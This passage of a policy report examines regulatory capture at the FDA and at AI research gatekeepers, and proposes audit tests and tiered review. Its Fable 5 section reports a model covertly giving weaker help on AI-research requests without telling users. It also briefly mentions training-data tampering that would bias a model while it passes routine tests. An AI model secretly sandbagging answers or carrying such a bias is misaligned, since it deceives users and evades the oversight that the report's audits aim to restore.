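Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five boxed warnings but said the FDA had missed many itself. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gave the corrected figures as 15% of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5% of 226 others. The 10-point gap has a margin of error of about 8 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. If four of those 13 belonged in the second group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the difference.

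Carpenter and other colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger 2012 study. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the study contained clear errors and left out obvious differences between drugs. After correcting the data and accounting for those differences, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Nardinelli was an FDA economist, and the agency had an interest in the answer, but Carpenter also had an interest in defending his published result. A link between deadlines and safety problems is plausible but remains unsettled.

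Even a firm link between deadlines and safety problems would not prove capture. Reviewers who run out of time make mistakes no matter who set the deadline, and patients' groups had also wanted faster decisions. If the FDA favoured the most influential companies, their drugs should have more safety problems, but the deadline comparison does not test this. The policy may also have served the public interest, since the best estimate is that faster review saved more life-years than it lost. Companies have an unusual say in how the FDA works, but the public has probably still gained from the fee system, so it looks like weak capture at most.

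### Reviewers' careers and advisers' votes

A reviewer who hopes to work for a drug company may not want to offend one. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced 55 people who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders at the FDA. Of the 26 who had left, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. The study did not examine whether those 15 had been more lenient as reviewers. Their moves alone don't show capture, because few other employers need somebody who can assess a cancer trial, and a company might prefer to hire a reviewer with a reputation for rigour.

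The best evidence that reviewers favour potential employers comes from the US patent office. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. The examiners were also more generous to other firms they might have wanted to work for, and the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring. This timing is hard to explain if the examiners just happened to get better applications from their future employers. The FDA is harder to study this way because its reviewers work in teams and decide on far fewer applications. Working in teams may also make it harder for a reviewer to favour a firm.

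Outside advisers are easier to study because they vote in public. Genevieve Pham-Kanter (2014) examined the votes of nearly 1,400 members of FDA drug committees from 1997 to 2011. Compared with members who had no financial ties, those with ties only to the company whose drug was under review had about 1.5 times the odds of voting for it. Members who served on that company's advisory board, but not on a competitor's, had about five times the odds. If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, members of these two groups would have chances of about 60% and 83%. Members who also had ties to competitors showed no clear bias.

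Payment may not have changed anybody's mind, since companies probably recruit experts who already like their approach. The effect on the FDA is much the same, because a committee full of such experts will lean toward the company either way. Patient and consumer representatives can also have indirect ties to industry. RAPS's *Study* (2026), a news report from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, describes research finding that at some meetings more than half of these representatives had connections to groups with active industry ties.

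### Aduhelm

The 2021 approval of the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm is the strongest single piece of evidence for capture at the FDA. Its manufacturer, Biogen, stopped two large trials in 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. After more data came in, one trial suggested that a high dose slowed patients' decline slightly, while the other showed no benefit. In November 2020 the FDA asked 11 outside advisers whether the favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten said no and one was uncertain.

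The FDA approved Aduhelm seven months later on different grounds. It concluded that the drug cleared amyloid, a protein that builds up in patients' brains, and that this was reasonably likely to help them. It had not asked the advisers to vote on that argument, and three of them resigned.

Two committees of the US House of Representatives investigated the FDA's approval of Biogen's drug Aduhelm and published their findings in December 2022. They counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges between the FDA and Biogen in the year from July 2019, and found that the agency had not kept proper records of all its contacts. They also criticised the FDA for working with Biogen on a joint briefing document for the agency's advisers. The FDA answered that frequent contact with companies is part of its job and that it had based the approval on the scientific evidence. In January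 2025 the health department's inspector general reported concerns about 3 of the 24 accelerated approvals it had reviewed, including Aduhelm's.

These findings meet much of Carpenter and Moss's standard. The law defines the public interest, Biogen plainly worked for approval, and the FDA departed from its normal practice. But the findings do not establish that Biogen's efforts caused the decision. Patients' groups also campaigned for the drug, and senior reviewers may have believed the amyloid argument. That argument looks stronger now than it did in 2021, because lecanemab, another drug that clears amyloid, modestly slowed decline in a later trial. Three troubling approvals out of 24 are too few to show that the FDA consistently favours industry, but they are enough to justify better records and separate briefing documents.

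### Vouchers, peptides and political pressure

Political leaders can also capture a gatekeeper. In June 2025 the FDA, under commissioner Martin Makary, announced a pilot programme of national priority vouchers. A company with a voucher could get a decision in one or two months instead of 10 to 12. To qualify, a drug had to serve at least one of five national priorities, which included affordability and moving production to the United States as well as unmet medical need.

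*FDA Reportedly Shelves Commissioner's National Priority Voucher Program* (McGovern, 2026) reports that the FDA awarded 22 vouchers and approved 12 of the drugs, several of them at least eight months early. If a drug would earn $1.5 billion a year and its patent expires on a fixed date, approval eight months earlier adds $1 billion in sales. In Laffont and Tirole's terms, *G* was very large and officials had wide discretion over who received it. The programme drew scrutiny over possible preferential treatment for companies that had met President Trump's demands, for example by lowering prices.

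That concern is an allegation, and it is hard to test. A voucher for a company that cut its prices could be a reward for political loyalty, or it could be the programme working as announced, since lower prices help patients and affordability was an official criterion. To tell which, an investigator would need to know which companies applied and failed, and whether similar price cuts earned similar treatment. Drug companies themselves wanted more openness, according to RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program*.

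The reviews are a separate worry. Voucher applications went to a council of officials and then to senior leaders, although the relevant FDA centre kept the final decision and the legal standard for approval did not change. In RAPS's *DIA* (2026), Peter Stein, who once ran the FDA's Office of New Drugs, called the one- to two-month timeline almost "an insult to the FDA reviewers". If the deadline studies are right, such short reviews should lead to more safety problems, but most of the approvals are too recent to show them.

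In November 2026 Reuters reported that the FDA had shelved the programme, awarded no vouchers since Makary left in May, and put career scientists back in charge of the timelines for the remaining drugs. The health department denied this and said the pilot was continuing while the agency considered public feedback.

The dispute over peptides offers clearer evidence about who chose the decision-makers. Peptides are short chains of amino acids, and some are fashionable as injections for fitness and recovery. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has praised several of them. In June 2026 FDA scientists said there was too little evidence to let specialised pharmacies make some of them, and an advisory panel was due to consider the question in July. Earlier panels on peptides were made up of academics and researchers, but Perrone (2026), in *FDA panel on peptides will include experts who promote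 the unproven chemicals*, reports that the new one consisted mainly of people who prescribe, produce or promote them.

At least seven members of the FDA panel reviewing peptides had ties to peptide businesses or clinics, according to a Washington Post report quoted in *The perplexing promotion of peptides* (Schwitzer, 2026). RAPS's *This Week at FDA* reported that FDA staff raised concerns internally about conflicts of interest before the meeting. The panel then backed six of the seven peptides under review. *FDA panel endorses broader use of certain peptides* (Fidler, 2026) describes narrow votes for four of them despite a lack of substantive evidence that they were safe or beneficial.

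Pham-Kanter's evidence suggests that a panel chosen this way was likely to favour wider access before it heard any testimony. The second part of Carpenter and Moss's test depends on what the FDA does with the panel's advice, because an advisory vote does not itself change policy. On the third part, peptide sellers may have lobbied for a friendlier panel, or Kennedy may have wanted one out of conviction. Either could amount to capture if the agency kept making such choices against the evidence.

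The Aduhelm and peptide cases also show why counting how often an agency ignores its advisers is not enough. FDA leaders overrode a sceptical outside panel on Aduhelm, whereas the sceptics on peptides were the agency's own scientists, and following the advisory panel would mean overriding them.

Frequent changes of leadership make political control easier. After Makary resigned, acting commissioner Kyle Diamantas reversed some of Makary's policies. The White House nominated Heidi Overton in August and withdrew the nomination in November. On November 30 Kennedy named Sara Brenner, a White House policy aide who had held the post before, the next acting commissioner. *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as ‘acting’ commissioner* (Gardner, 2026) quotes some analysts as saying that the agency may have no permanent head for the rest of Trump's term. An acting commissioner serves without Senate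 confirmation and is easier to replace, which weakens one protection against pressure from above. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency had more than 1,000 open jobs in November, after layoffs and early retirements in 2025.

None of this proves that anyone improperly influenced a particular decision. Analysts expected the failed nomination to cause little disruption, and the FDA had by then appointed permanent directors for its drug and biologics centres. Investigations into the Aduhelm case have been completed, but the public evidence about vouchers and peptides still consists of press reports, staff objections and official denials. A senior Democrat asked for an investigation in July, but only into the effects of staff cuts.

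Liu (2026) reports in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* that the FDA appears to have stopped, at least for now, publishing the letters that explain why it refused to approve a drug. Without these letters, it is much harder for outsiders to check whether the agency gave more lenient reviews to companies that pleased the White House.

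## How an AI gatekeeper could be captured

Companies and officials can influence an AI classifier's decisions through the people who build, fund and direct it, even though the classifier itself can't be swayed by a job offer. A change those people make once applies to every later decision. Suppose 50 human reviewers each decide 200 proposals a year. Anyone who wanted to bend all 10,000 decisions would have to win over all 50 reviewers, any of whom might talk to a reporter. If one classifier made those decisions, a single edit to its rules could bend them all.

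Capture is in one respect easier to detect in software than in a committee, because an auditor can run the old and new versions of a classifier on the same proposals and list every decision that changed. An auditor can't rerun a committee's earlier judgment once its members have changed their minds. But the auditor needs copies of both versions of the classifier, and the people best placed to bias it usually control access to them.

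### Points of control

Whoever writes the rules decides what counts as dangerous. A developer that sells its own drug-design service could cite safety to restrict molecular design for everyone else while exempting its own scientists from screening. Because a rule that looks neutral may apply only to competitors, an outsider could spot this only if the developer published both the rules and the list of people exempt from them.

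An AI gatekeeper could be captured through the choice of experts who label projects, which is hard to check. Suppose three experts from a large pool label each borderline project, the majority decides, and 40% of the pool would call such projects dangerous. About 35% of the projects will then be labelled dangerous. If somebody replaces a fifth of the pool, so that 60% would call such projects dangerous, the share labelled dangerous rises to about 65% without any change to the rules. Accuracy tests would probably miss this, since the same experts are likely to label the test cases. To detect it, an outsider would need to know who the experts were, what financial ties they had and how often they disagreed.

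Engineers who train and update the model can shift its decisions without changing the rules or the labels, for example by lowering the cut-off for one subject. Outsiders usually learn only that an update has happened. Someone with access to the training data could also tamper with it so that the model favours certain applicants but performs normally on routine tests.

Funders and governments have less direct control over the system. A funder can reward one kind of decision, and outsiders can see this incentive if the contract is public. An official can overrule the system or order its owner to change it, and may keep the order secret.

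### Fable 5's hidden limits on AI research

When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it wrote rules in an area where it had an obvious commercial interest. The model's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures, included a paragraph on requests related to cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the system would detect these requests and deliberately give weaker help without telling the user. Requests about biology and cybersecurity instead triggered a visible switch to a less powerful model.

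Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. It said enforcing the restriction this way "avoids accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms".

Critics objected within hours. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier AI research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same, which would increase its lead. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the policy would hold back people developing AI to study cancer and Alzheimer's disease.

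Anthropic reversed the hidden part of the policy the next day and apologised. It explained, as quoted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard can cover a narrower set of requests, which let the company launch quickly with few false positives. Anthropic called this "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would now visibly go to an older model, Opus 4.8, and warned that users might see more false positives.

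The argument about probing has some merit, because a visible block shows an attacker when to rephrase. But Anthropic had accepted that weakness for biology and cybersecurity, where misuse could kill people or cripple computer systems. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, makes this objection in *Anthropic walks back silently nerfing AI researchers*, and argues that Anthropic should have delayed the release if the visible safeguard was not ready.

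The reversal did not settle whether Anthropic was restricting its rivals, because the restriction stayed. Anthropic chose it deliberately and stood to gain from it, which meets part of the standard of proof used for the FDA. Whether it worked against the public interest is disputed. If faster AI development elsewhere is dangerous, slowing it could serve the public as well as Anthropic. Anthropic's motives would be easier to judge if we knew whether it put any comparable limit on its own researchers, and whether it treated academics, who mostly cannot afford to train a frontier model, differently from companies that can. Lambert wanted academic and nonprofit researchers to have access without the safeguards, and saw no valid reason to refuse them except a wish to control frontier AI.

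For a research gatekeeper, secretly weakened help is worse than a refusal. A scientist who gets a poor answer may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it, and will not appeal because there is no decision to appeal. The gatekeeper will also record the request as approved.

Outsiders would also have struggled to find the limits if Anthropic had not disclosed them. The limits affected 0.03% of traffic, so an auditor who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had only about a 26% chance of triggering them even once, and would then have seen only a disappointing answer. Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the limits, even though it did so deep in a long document.

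### Paying a screener to say no

Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, is testing a gatekeeper that earns money from refusals. Under a pilot called WISeR, which began in January 2026, doctors in six states need advance approval for 41 types of service that officials consider vulnerable to waste or fraud. Private contractors review the requests with the help of AI.

CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, sets out the terms in *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*. A contractor can earn a payment for denying a request that fails Medicare's coverage rules, unless the denial is overturned on resubmission or appeal. CMS calculates the payment by taking Medicare's average spending on that service in the region and applying a discount, a payment rate and a quality adjustment. The contractor earns nothing for an approval. Medicare's usual regional contractors are instead paid for the cost of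 their reviews, according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*.

CMS has safeguards against wrongful denials. A licensed clinician must confirm every denial, and doctors can resubmit a denied request as often as they like. The contractor pays to handle resubmissions but gets at most one payment per patient for a given service. CMS also audits decisions, and it can withhold payment or remove a contractor from the pilot.

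The quality adjustment looks like the weakest of these. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS for the pilot's records, found that low quality scores reduce payments by only 5–10%. Suppose a contractor makes *D* justified denials, a poor score cuts all its payments by a share *q*, and resubmissions and appeals reverse a share *r* of its wrongful denials. If every denial pays the same and reviews cost nothing, wrongful denials raise the contractor's income once their number exceeds

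*Dq* / ((1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)).

With 1,000 justified denials, a 10% penalty and half of the wrongful denials reversed, the contractor makes a net gain once it issues more than about 222 wrongful denials. If doctors and patients get 90% of them reversed, the threshold rises to about 1,111. Reversals protect patients much better than the quality penalty, but only if people keep contesting denials. The threat of removal may matter more than reversals or the penalty.

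Use of the targeted services fell quickly. A study in JAMA, described in Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026), compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients there received 15% fewer steroid injections for back pain than expected, and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services. The gap was widest in the first three months. In *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, Levin-Scherz (2026) adds that use of untargeted services did not change significantly, so a general fall in treatment is an unlikely explanation. The records also included patients outside Medicare, so the fall among Medicare patients was probably larger.

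Hannah Neprash, who led the study, said it could not show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The denial figures don't settle that question either. EFF reports that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. But CMS had chosen these services because it suspected that many of the treatments were unnecessary, so an honest reviewer might also have refused many requests. CMS sent several warnings to four of the six contractors, including one to Virtix about "denial patterns that raise questions", but Hanson notes that the letters do not establish that patients lost care they needed.

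Some of the problems were unrelated to the payment terms. One request went unanswered for 83 days. Innovaccer, the contractor in Ohio, told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request until its unfinished software was ready, even though it earned nothing for approvals. Delays and paperwork could have reduced treatment even if CMS had paid a flat fee.

CMS could measure the effect of the payment terms by paying some contractors a fixed fee per review and others a share of savings, then having independent doctors check a random sample of each group's decisions. As long as every contractor works under the same terms, nobody can separate the effect of those terms from the effect of the review itself.

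Payment could bias research screening in either direction. A vendor that earned a fee for each DNA order it blocked would have a reason to block harmless ones, while a vendor that earned a fee for each completed sale would have a reason to approve dangerous ones. A flat fee removes both incentives, though a vendor that wants its contract renewed may still lean toward whatever its client prefers. (Having somebody other than the client check the decisions would help.)

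### The export-control directive

On June 12, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, and that it covered any transfer of Fable 5 and its sister model, Mythos 5, to any foreign person worldwide. A US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for all customers, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains.

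The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig says the concern was cybersecurity tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

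The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. By then Anthropic had built a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but produced more false positives. ICTbusiness' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models* reports that, according to Anthropic, researchers from the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. If that is right, it weakens the case for shutting the model down. But the report of a bypass was a real security reason to investigate, and the government ended the order soon after a fix.

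Lutnick's announcement caused some confusion about what the government had wanted. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick said that officials had worked to ensure that Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests, which could mean political influence over the model's answers. But Enterprise AI World quotes him as referring to "alignment across the US Government", which could mean only that the agencies had agreed. Without the letter or a record of the talks, outsiders cannot tell whether officials asked for anything besides the new classifier.

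### The NSA's reported request

In early December the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks codes and protects American ones, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency also wanted them to confine further work to a small team that coordinated closely with it. Such research is dual-use because a newly discovered weakness helps both attackers and the people who need to replace the code.

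On December 5 the companies issued a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026), that neither confirmed the request nor announced a pause. Their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government promptly and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They said the findings were not an immediate threat and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards. They had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. But they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

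A day later, VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the administration had asked for a pause and that it was unclear whether all the companies had complied. VandeHei also reported that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows, that the administration had rejected or pulled back several, and that the arrangement was in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". On December 8 the NSA said it was not slowing AI, according to Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*. The evidence that the request was made therefore comes from press reports that the agency disputes.

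If the NSA did request a pause, it may have wanted to reduce the chance that China or criminals would steal a method for breaking codes, or to keep a useful weakness to itself. On December 2, the agency issued a public warning urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography. This favours the first explanation, because a weakness loses its value to a codebreaker once everyone stops using the vulnerable code.

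### Security direction or capture?

Governments have good reasons to direct some dangerous research and cannot always explain them in public. During the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic proposed its own test for government intervention. EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes it as saying that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

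| | Fable 5 directive | Reported NSA request |
|---|---|---|
| **Legal form** | Licence requirement under export-control law | No legal order reported |
| **Who had to comply** | One company | At least two companies asked |
| **Public reasons** | Mostly through Anthropic | A general warning about encryption |
| **End** | Lifted after 18 days | No end date reported |

Neither case was handled very openly. The government had not published the directive when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* analysed it, and Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called it an unprecedented use of export-control law that raised legal questions. The reported NSA request is formally less coercive. But an informal request gives a company nothing to challenge in court, and a company that depends on the government's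 goodwill may not feel free to refuse.

Publishing the details of a bypass or a broken code could help attackers, so secrecy alone does not prove capture. Whether the government treats companies equally is more informative. If it left another company's model alone despite the same weakness, security would be a poor explanation for the order. An order is also easier to defend if it stops one technique and expires once somebody has tested the fix than if it gives officials a continuing say over what a model may discuss. A judge or inspector with security clearance could check for equal treatment and review the order's scope without publishing the dangerous details.

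### Testing for capture

An auditor who cannot see inside a gatekeeper can still test it for bias with an affiliation-swap audit. The auditor submits two copies of the same proposal, one attributed to a famous university and the other to an obscure one, and compares the decisions. Suppose the decisions differ in 30 of 300 such pairs. An unbiased gatekeeper should favour each university in about 15 of those 30. If the gatekeeper favours the famous one in 22, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven less than 2% of the time.

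In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) audited GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They had the model act as editor and reviewer for ten recent papers from a leading journal. They varied the author's name and university, using Harvard, Stanford and two little-known public universities in the same states. Across 402,500 responses, papers from the less prestigious universities received lower quality scores in every field. The effect on recommendations to reject was smaller, and most of it was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons. One exception was that, relative to men, women received more rejections at the less prestigious universities than at the prestigious ones.

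Hiding authors' names may not be enough to prevent this. GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who wrote six of the ten papers before Howell and colleagues altered the titles and abstracts. They also describe an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers, in which language models gave higher ratings to work from elite institutions and top male authors than to the same papers without names. In a separate audit of nine models reviewing machine-learning papers, some biases barely showed in the final ratings but showed up in the probabilities the models gave to each possible rating. An auditor should therefore collect a gatekeeper's risk scores as well as its decisions.

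Switching a gatekeeper to a different model could reverse its bias without anyone intending it. In *Need or Reputation?*, AlDahoul, Abdul Karim and Tan (2026) asked five models to play a professor who could share an article, a dataset or a CV with only one of two people. One person was from one of 32 countries in the Global North, and the other was from one of 80 in the Global South. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 favoured the Global South, mostly when the country was poor. Two small models, Gemma and Llama, favoured the Global North.

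When AlDahoul and colleagues ran a pilot with one request at a time, all five models approved everything. The preferences appeared only when the models had to choose. An audit of a research gatekeeper should likewise use borderline proposals, because obviously safe ones will pass no matter who sends them.

These studies measured judgments of quality or access rather than danger. The bias they found is not capture, since nobody appears to have put it there for gain, but it would start to look like capture if the institutions that benefited knew about it and worked to keep it. Treating institutions differently can also be legitimate. A university with a secure laboratory and a good safety record is a safer place to study a dangerous virus, so the auditor should swap institutions with similar facilities and records.

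One test for favoritism compares the gatekeeper's approval rates for real proposals of equal assessed risk, rather than using invented proposals. Suppose the gatekeeper approves 90% of proposals from its owner's business partners and 60% of those from everyone else. The gap may only mean that the partners propose safer work. If it persists among proposals that all have an estimated risk of 1–2%, safer work doesn't explain it. The estimates must come from outside experts who don't know who the applicants are. A captured gatekeeper might score a partner's 3% risk as 1%, and a comparison based on its own scores would then miss the favoritism.

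The auditor can also run the same archive of proposals through the system before and after each rule change. Suppose an update approves 40 proposals out of 1,000 that the old version rejected. If the developer's partners wrote 10% of the archive, and the update affected everyone alike, they should have about four of the new approvals. If they have 30, the developer needs to explain why. A similar archive of chatbot requests could have shown what Anthropic's June classifier blocked besides the technique that worried the government. The archive has to stay secret so that the developer can't tune the system to pass. It also needs new proposals as science changes.

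Fable 5's original limits on AI research could have passed all three tests, because the system accepted the requests and then answered them badly. To catch this, an auditor would have to collect answers from versions with and without the limits, and have experts grade them without knowing which version wrote each one.

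## Tiers, referral, trusted access and appeals

An impartial gatekeeper still makes mistakes. Changing how it combines its reviewers' decisions can change how often it blocks safe research or approves dangerous research, even if each reviewer's accuracy stays the same.

### Combining reviewers

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz analysed this in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986). They called the system a hierarchy if a project needs every reviewer's approval, and a polyarchy if any one reviewer's approval is enough. Suppose each reviewer approves 90% of safe projects and 10% of dangerous ones, and the reviewers' mistakes are independent.

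| Rule | Safe projects approved | Dangerous projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| **One reviewer decides** | 90% | 10% |
| **Both of two must approve** | 81% | 1% |
| **Either of two can approve** | 99% | 19% |
| **Two of three must approve** | 97.2% | 2.8% |

Adding a second reviewer reduces one type of error but increases the other. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 proposals are dangerous, and a false approval is 999 times as bad as a false rejection. The total loss is 1,998 whether the system uses one reviewer, requires approval from both of two reviewers, or accepts approval from either. Requiring two approvals out of three cuts the loss to about 559, because no single mistake decides the outcome. This adds little work, since the third reviewer only has to read the 18% of proposals on which the other two disagree.

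If a false approval were ten times worse than that, requiring both approvals would do slightly better than requiring two out of three, with a loss of about 2,897 compared with 3,077. Giving every reviewer a veto therefore makes sense for research that could cause a catastrophe, but is hard to justify for most other work.

These figures assume independent mistakes, but two copies of one AI model have the same knowledge, so their mistakes aren't independent. If one copy fails to recognise a toxin from its sequence, the other will too, and a trick that gets past one will get past both. The second copy can catch a random slip, but requiring both to approve would leave the rates at about 90% and 10%.

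Using models from different companies gives only limited protection against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one public leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

Screens that work in different ways make fewer of the same mistakes. In the Indian grant study by Nagarajappa and colleagues, the keyword rules and the language model were both wrong on about 70 proposals, compared with about 54 expected if their errors were unrelated. A gatekeeper that wants an independent second check should therefore use different evidence, such as a comparison of DNA sequences or a phone call to the applicant's laboratory.

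### Whether people overrule the AI

A human reviewer who sees the AI's recommendation may not be independent of it either. In the example above, if the reviewer copies the AI half the time and judges independently the other half, requiring both to approve lets through 5.5% of dangerous projects instead of 1%.

In some systems, people almost never disagree with the software. Poland once used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported that they did so in fewer than 1% of cases. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 claims in two months with the help of software, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna said the process was a simple way to speed up payment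 for routine care. A low rate of disagreement could mean that the software is usually right, but 1.2 seconds is too little time to review a medical claim.

Experiments can distinguish deference to an AI from agreement with it because the researchers know which recommendations are wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced were also less accurate when the suggestion was wrong, but their accuracy fell less, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

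People do not always defer to AI. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a Pennsylvania child-welfare hotline where a technical fault had produced some wrong risk scores. Staff, who had other information about each family, were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the right ones. In another radiology experiment, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that doctors gave the AI's predictions too little weight.

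A research gatekeeper shouldn't assume that its reviewers will either defer to the AI's risk score or discount it. It can have them write down their own estimate before they see the score, then record whether they change it. It can also plant a few test proposals among the real ones and show reviewers a deliberately wrong score for them. If reviewers approve 90% of the dangerous test proposals when they are marked "low risk" but 10% when they have no score, their approval adds little information beyond the AI's score.

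### A tiered process

Most projects don't need three reviewers, so in a tiered process a quick screen clears low-risk work, experts decide the uncertain cases, and a full review covers research that could do the most harm. Suppose the screen in the example flags 509 proposals, experts settle 450 of them in two weeks, and the other 59 then wait another 90 days for a full review. The waits add up to about 34 years across all the proposals, compared with about 125 years if all 509 had a 90-day review.

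The worst hazards should go to full review whatever score the screen gives them, because the referral formula sets the threshold for referring a possible catastrophe far below any risk a classifier can estimate. A simple rule can send every proposal to make influenza more transmissible to the top tier.

The guidance for funders from NTI works much like this. A funder first judges scientific merit, and checks only shortlisted proposals for danger. Under the rapid screen, a laboratory proposal needs detailed assessment if it involves any of the following:

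- a pathogen that can cause an epidemic or pandemic;
- a change likely to make a biological agent more harmful on a large scale;
- an agent whose potential to spread or cause severe harm is unknown.

The bird influenza study from the start of this report would probably meet two of these conditions. In the detailed assessment, the funder would separately consider how bad and how likely an accident or misuse could be. A mutation that lets the virus infect mammals makes the possible harm worse. Infected animals, procedures that create aerosols and inexperienced safety staff make harm more likely.

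The virologist would then have to meet four requirements: conduct the work safely and responsibly, take measures to minimise the remaining risk, offer substantial near-term public health benefits with a plausible plan to share them fairly, and have no safer way to reach the same goals. NTI also has the funder consider whether the same money could do as much good elsewhere, for example in vaccine development. If the project passes, the funder and the virologist agree on precautions.

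Checking merit first saves reviewers' time, but it also means the proposals they turn down are better than average, so each false rejection does more harm. The requirement for near-term benefits is the most likely source of overcaution. A study of how a virus enters cells could be valuable and still be many years from a treatment. The guidance also has no numerical threshold, so two careful funders could follow every step and reach opposite decisions.

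### Approval with conditions

A funder can often reduce a project's danger without refusing it, by setting conditions on where the work happens, who does it, what the researchers publish and when they must stop. NTI's *Bio Funders Compact* (2024) lists grant clauses that require researchers to report accidents and near misses, and to tell the funder if a change of plan creates new risks. The funder can review publications and can suspend or end the grant after a major violation. Under the later guidance, researchers must also have a plan to pause and notify the funder if they find something unexpectedly dangerous.

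Suppose a project has a 2% chance of being dangerous, and a false approval is 999 times as bad as a false rejection. If a false rejection counts as a loss of 1, approving the project outright has an expected loss of about 20, and refusing it 0.98. If better containment and a weakened strain would cut the risk to 0.02% but make the project a fifth less useful, approving it on those conditions has an expected loss of about 0.40, less than half the loss from refusal.

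That advantage depends on the researchers following the conditions. If the full 2% risk returns whenever they don't, conditional approval becomes worse than refusal once the chance of a breach exceeds about 3%. A funder that never inspects a laboratory has little reason to believe the chance is lower than that. The compact therefore includes periodic and unscheduled reviews after the funder has paid the grant.

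Each condition also has to match the hazard. Containment can help prevent a leak, which delaying publication cannot, but it doesn't stop anyone from reading a dangerous method in a journal. When Microsoft researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past DNA screening software, the danger was the information. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes how they began a confidential project in late 2023, spent ten months working with partners on tests and fixes, and published only once DNA companies had widely adopted the fixes. By contrast, a condition to postpone publication "until the risk has passed", with no test for when that is, could amount to a permanent ban.

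### What trusted access changes

Trusted access means fewer restrictions for users whose identity, institution and purpose the gatekeeper has checked. The same request carries a lower estimated risk when it comes from a verified user. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people who ask a certain virology question mean harm, and a developer should answer only if the risk is below 1 in 10,000. If verification keeps out 95% of the people who mean harm and 20% of honest researchers, the risk among verified users falls to about 1 in 16,000. The developer can now answer verified users, but a fifth of honest researchers still get no answer.

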